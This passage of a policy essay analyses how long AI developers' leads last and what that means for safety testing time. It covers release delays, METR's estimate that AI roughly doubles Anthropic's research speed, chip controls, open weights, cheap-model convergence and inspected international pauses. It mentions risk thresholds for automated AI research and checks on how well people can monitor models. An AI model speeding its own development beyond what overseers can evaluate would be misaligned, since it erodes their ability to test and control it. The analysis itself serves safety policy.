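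A developer that delays releasing a finished model, unlike one that pauses development, can keep improving it in private. It loses sales, and perhaps customers to a rival that releases first, but it gives rivals nothing new to train on. In the first section, Heron's rival needed four months to reach Heron's level while better models kept coming out, and eight if development stopped. The rival would also need eight months if Heron's developer continued its research but released and leaked nothing. Researchers talk and change jobs, so the real figure would probably be between four and eight months.

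Delaying a model's release does not reduce dangers inside the company, where staff keep using and improving the model. Pausing development gives safety researchers time to study one model before a stronger one replaces it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve their safety and security, and that this had hurt it competitively.

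Gan also estimates how much a pause might reduce the risk, starting from the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. With a second country also racing, the chance is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent. But this assumes that the danger ends once the leader has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, for example because the leader can then protect everyone from the follower's system. If the follower's system remains dangerous, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Because the starting figure is a judgment, these estimates are better evidence of how much the case for waiting depends on that assumption than of how large the risk is.

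Gan's results also conflict with the AI Futures Project's view of when to slow down. The Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when the models are most dangerous but also most useful for safety research. It wants independent assessors to estimate each company's risk and the government to cap it. In Gan's simulations, a fixed monthly cap on risk raises the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late and the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. Spreading the delay over the whole period lowers the chance to 41 percent. The Project would relax its cap if China sped up, which Gan's fixed cap doesn't allow for, so the simulation is evidence against rigid caps more than against late slowdowns.

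### AI that speeds up its own development

Leads could also change because AI now helps to build AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

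The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

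Whether doubling the speed of a leader's research lengthens its lead depends on what happens to the follower. The table applies Gan's formulas to Heron and Finch and shows where the lead settles in each case after about a year, provided the leader keeps releasing its models.

| What speeds up | Gap | Lag | Catch-up time if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | 4 months | 8 months |
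| The frontier, twofold | 22.5 points | 4.5 months | 11.5 months |
| The frontier and the follower's own research, twofold | 20 points | 4 months | 8 months |
| The same, and learning from the leader, twofold | 10 points | 2 months | 4 months |

If only the leader speeds up, the gap in points more than doubles but the lag grows by only two weeks, because a faster leader also gives its follower more to learn. Analysts who measure leads in months would see almost no change, but testers would notice that the frontier rises by ten points during a two-month evaluation instead of five.

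In the last row, AI speeds up copying too, and every interval halves. This is a realistic possibility because METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and matching a published score is better specified than inventing something new. Followers can also download strong models to help with their research, although they still need computing power for experiments, and the leader has the best models first.

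Outsiders may learn of such changes late. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of the report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said it cut so much evidence from the assessment METR published in November because the information could speed up its rivals. If so, keeping it secret protects the lead but makes it harder for anyone else to know how long the lead is.

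### Chips and security

Export controls are meant to slow a follower's own research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that there was no reason to help it during a critical period, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Abiri doubts that such controls preserve a lead. He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign the controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But chip companies' patents don't show how many advanced chips a Chinese AI developer can buy. DeepSeek is better evidence for his view, because it trained a competitive model on less powerful chips by using them more efficiently. However, it is only one company, and it might have done better with more chips.

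Gan compares slowing the follower's own research with making it harder for the follower to learn from the leader. The first two changes in the table roughly represent chip controls, and the last represents better protection of methods and models.

| Change | Time the follower needs if the leader stops |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
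| The follower's own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Learning from the leader halved | 14.9 months |

Even these large changes add only one to three months. Halving what a rival learns would be especially difficult, since companies would have to limit distillation, leaks and theft together. Gan doesn't estimate the costs.

Poor security can also cancel a leader's other advantages, such as having more chips. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. If a foreign state stole a new model's weights, the developer would lose its lead over that state as soon as the theft was complete. The Project therefore suggests that slowing development while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of ability than racing would.

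### Withheld models and closed weights

A company that keeps its best models private deprives rivals of answers to train on, but it also prevents hospitals and software maintainers from trying those models. The AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would let companies use AI in their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would then probably sell a model to the public before using it to build the next one, reversing the usual order, so society would see new abilities sooner and the leader's research would speed up less. Auditors would have to tell AI research apart from other work, which the Project thinks is feasible after some trial and error.

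The window would last longer if followers stopped publishing weights. Training a strong model is expensive, and a developer earns little from copies that people run on their own machines. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that their models will fall behind three to nine months later. It also predicts that closed developers will benefit from seeing how customers use their products at work, because training increasingly depends on realistic tasks. Open-weight developers see much less of how their models are used.

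By early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier, so any shortage of money had not yet visibly increased the lag. If Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the best open-weight model would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was almost six months behind. That would have added about three months to the open-weight lag, or perhaps less, since other open-weight developers might have tried harder.

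Governments could try to force the same result by banning open-weight models above a certain size. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that this would fail because training a strong model costs little compared with what companies spend on running models for customers. If one country bans such models, another can pay to train one and publish it. The essay also predicts that more governments will want open models as they realise how few companies control the best ones. But a ban that only delays the next release would still help defenders, so the argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few months.

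### Do cheaper models catch up anyway?

In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that cheap models would eventually do as well as expensive ones. They compared a developer that spends more on training every year with one whose budget stays the same. Both benefit from better chips and better methods. On a test with a maximum score, the richer developer approaches the maximum first, but the poorer one eventually catches up.

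Several of the same researchers have since limited the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap between the two developers closes depends on the measure. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap shrinks to nothing even though one developer's effective computing power grows exponentially faster. It proves that every measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more computing power never lowers the score. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. On other measures, the richer developer keeps or extends its lead.

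The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a task consists of several steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model with error rate *ε* per step completes *n* steps with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

| | Errors per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, now | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Expensive model, now | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
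| Cheap model, later | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| Expensive model, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | about 69,000 steps |

The expensive model's lead on the ten-step task shrinks from nine percentage points to one, but the longest task it can complete goes from ten times as long as the cheaper model's to a hundred times as long.

The convergence argument applies well to the evaluation window, because the window ends when an unguarded model reaches a fixed level of ability. If a model can guide a beginner through the key steps of making a weapon, it matters little that a newer model could do so more elegantly. Fogelson and colleagues give this as an example of a danger that many developers may eventually be able to reproduce. But some dangers have no fixed level, because an attacker may want to hit more targets, work faster or get past defenders who are also improving. A cheap model that matches last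 year's best attacker can therefore still fail against current defences.

Money may also buy only a modest advantage on a fixed task. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's errors through scale alone takes about 90 times as much computing power in its main training run. By the same relation, ten times as much computing power would reduce errors by only about 30 percent. These figures leave out reinforcement learning and better methods, which account for much of the leaders' recent progress.

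The theory doesn't predict when the cheaper model will arrive. On meek measures, the gap first widens and then narrows, and the widening could last for years. Secret methods can also slow the lower-budget developer, but it still catches up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that on bounded measures, chip controls delay a rival but don't hold it back permanently. The time available for testing and preparation depends on the length of the delay, which, under the theory, could be three months or three years.

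### Are leads durable enough to justify haste?

Abiri argues that the United States' AI lead over China is too short to justify giving up safety rules to protect it. Some politicians and companies say such rules would make the country lose its lead, an argument Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Both gaps narrowed even though American companies had far more computing power and almost 12 times as much private investment.

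The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test has a maximum score. The gap would have closed as both countries' models approached that score, whatever happened to their other abilities. But newer measurements support Abiri's main claim that leads last months, not decades. On the ECI, the leading Chinese developers were still four to six months behind in September 2026.

Abiri accepts that a short lead could be worth having if it brought decisive benefits, but he thinks that racing gives rivals the same dangerous abilities a few months later, while the risks remain. He also doubts that rules slow developers down much, and points out that China regulates its own companies. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023, but once companies knew what paperwork the authorities wanted, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks.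 A six-month review would use up a typical lead today, whereas one of a few weeks would not, so the effect of rules on a lead depends partly on how well officials run them.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay based on a simulation study, asks whether a lead could grow instead of shrinking. It describes three ways this might happen:

- **Faster research:** better AI speeds up the work of improving AI.
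- **Wider use:** more customers produce more data, which makes the product better and attracts more customers.
- **More hardware:** income from AI pays for more computing power, which brings in more income.

The study simulated a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of them, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Nearly all of these cases involved AI speeding up AI research, but in 82 the gap came from accumulation alone, mostly of hardware. The median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about ten years with faster research and 14.5 years without it, and the fastest cases took about three years.

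These percentages count combinations of assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. The model also includes only two blocs and leaves out alliances and military power. Still, it shows that ideas can spread freely without spreading wealth. A follower might copy every AI model within six months and still fall further behind in data centres and customers.

The two works therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Abiri mostly writes about abilities that spread within months, while *Decisive Economic Advantage* is about income gaps that build up over a decade. The spread of abilities matters more for the evaluation window, because a country could become 100 times as rich as its rival and still face criminals who have downloaded a hacking model that was the best available the previous winter.

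If compounding might make an early lead permanent, a government could see losing three months to testing as a serious setback. But in the simulations the outcome takes years to develop, and the follower can often still change it. Measures to slow the leader's progress and growth prevented a decisive advantage in over 90 percent of the cases driven by accumulation, even when the follower acted only after the leader's income was five times as large as its own. They worked in just 12 percent of the cases driven by faster research. The case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, and METR's evidence on that is uncertain and largely secret.

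### Agreed limits

A developer that waits alone can test only for as long as its lead lasts. If all the leading developers had to meet the same standard before going further, a three-month evaluation would delay each of them by three months, and none would fall behind the others by testing properly.

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc 2026: *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made it a company proposal. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to prove their safeguards before each new step (Faisal 2026: *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI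 wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of five means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between five equally likely continuations. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and applies to any language model, so developers could compare their results if they agreed on the same text and units.

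Perplexity is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It is calculated directly from the prediction error that Fogelson and colleagues discuss. That error changes less and less as models improve, so a small drop in perplexity may accompany a large gain in the length of task a model can complete. Reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models, can also make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

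Under voluntary limits, companies decide for themselves whether they have complied. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules. Government testing has weaknesses too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that under a proposed American framework, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Testing time would then depend on CAISI's staffing rather than on one company's lead, which is an improvement only if Congress pays for the staff.

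An agreement among American companies also leaves out Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish some of the models most likely to end the window. The AI Futures Project estimates that a slowdown in the United States alone could gain at most a year, while an international one could gain years or decades. It says a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to learn from.

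An international pause would need inspections, and Gan shows why they become harder the longer the pause lasts. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up. This falls to 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has to discover the secret programme and restart its own within that time.

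Gan uses invented payoffs to find when such a pause would break down. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for restraint. As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors must look harder to keep that chance. When the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, the inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating.

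| Terms of the pause | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.9 |
| Two months needed to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Inspections at twice the cost | Never |

A rival six months behind with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the two countries would never agree to pause at the original cost of inspection, but at half that cost they could at least begin a pause. Cheap and reliable inspection will therefore matter more if China's computing power approaches America's. An agreement signed in a hurry would not leave enough time to develop it.
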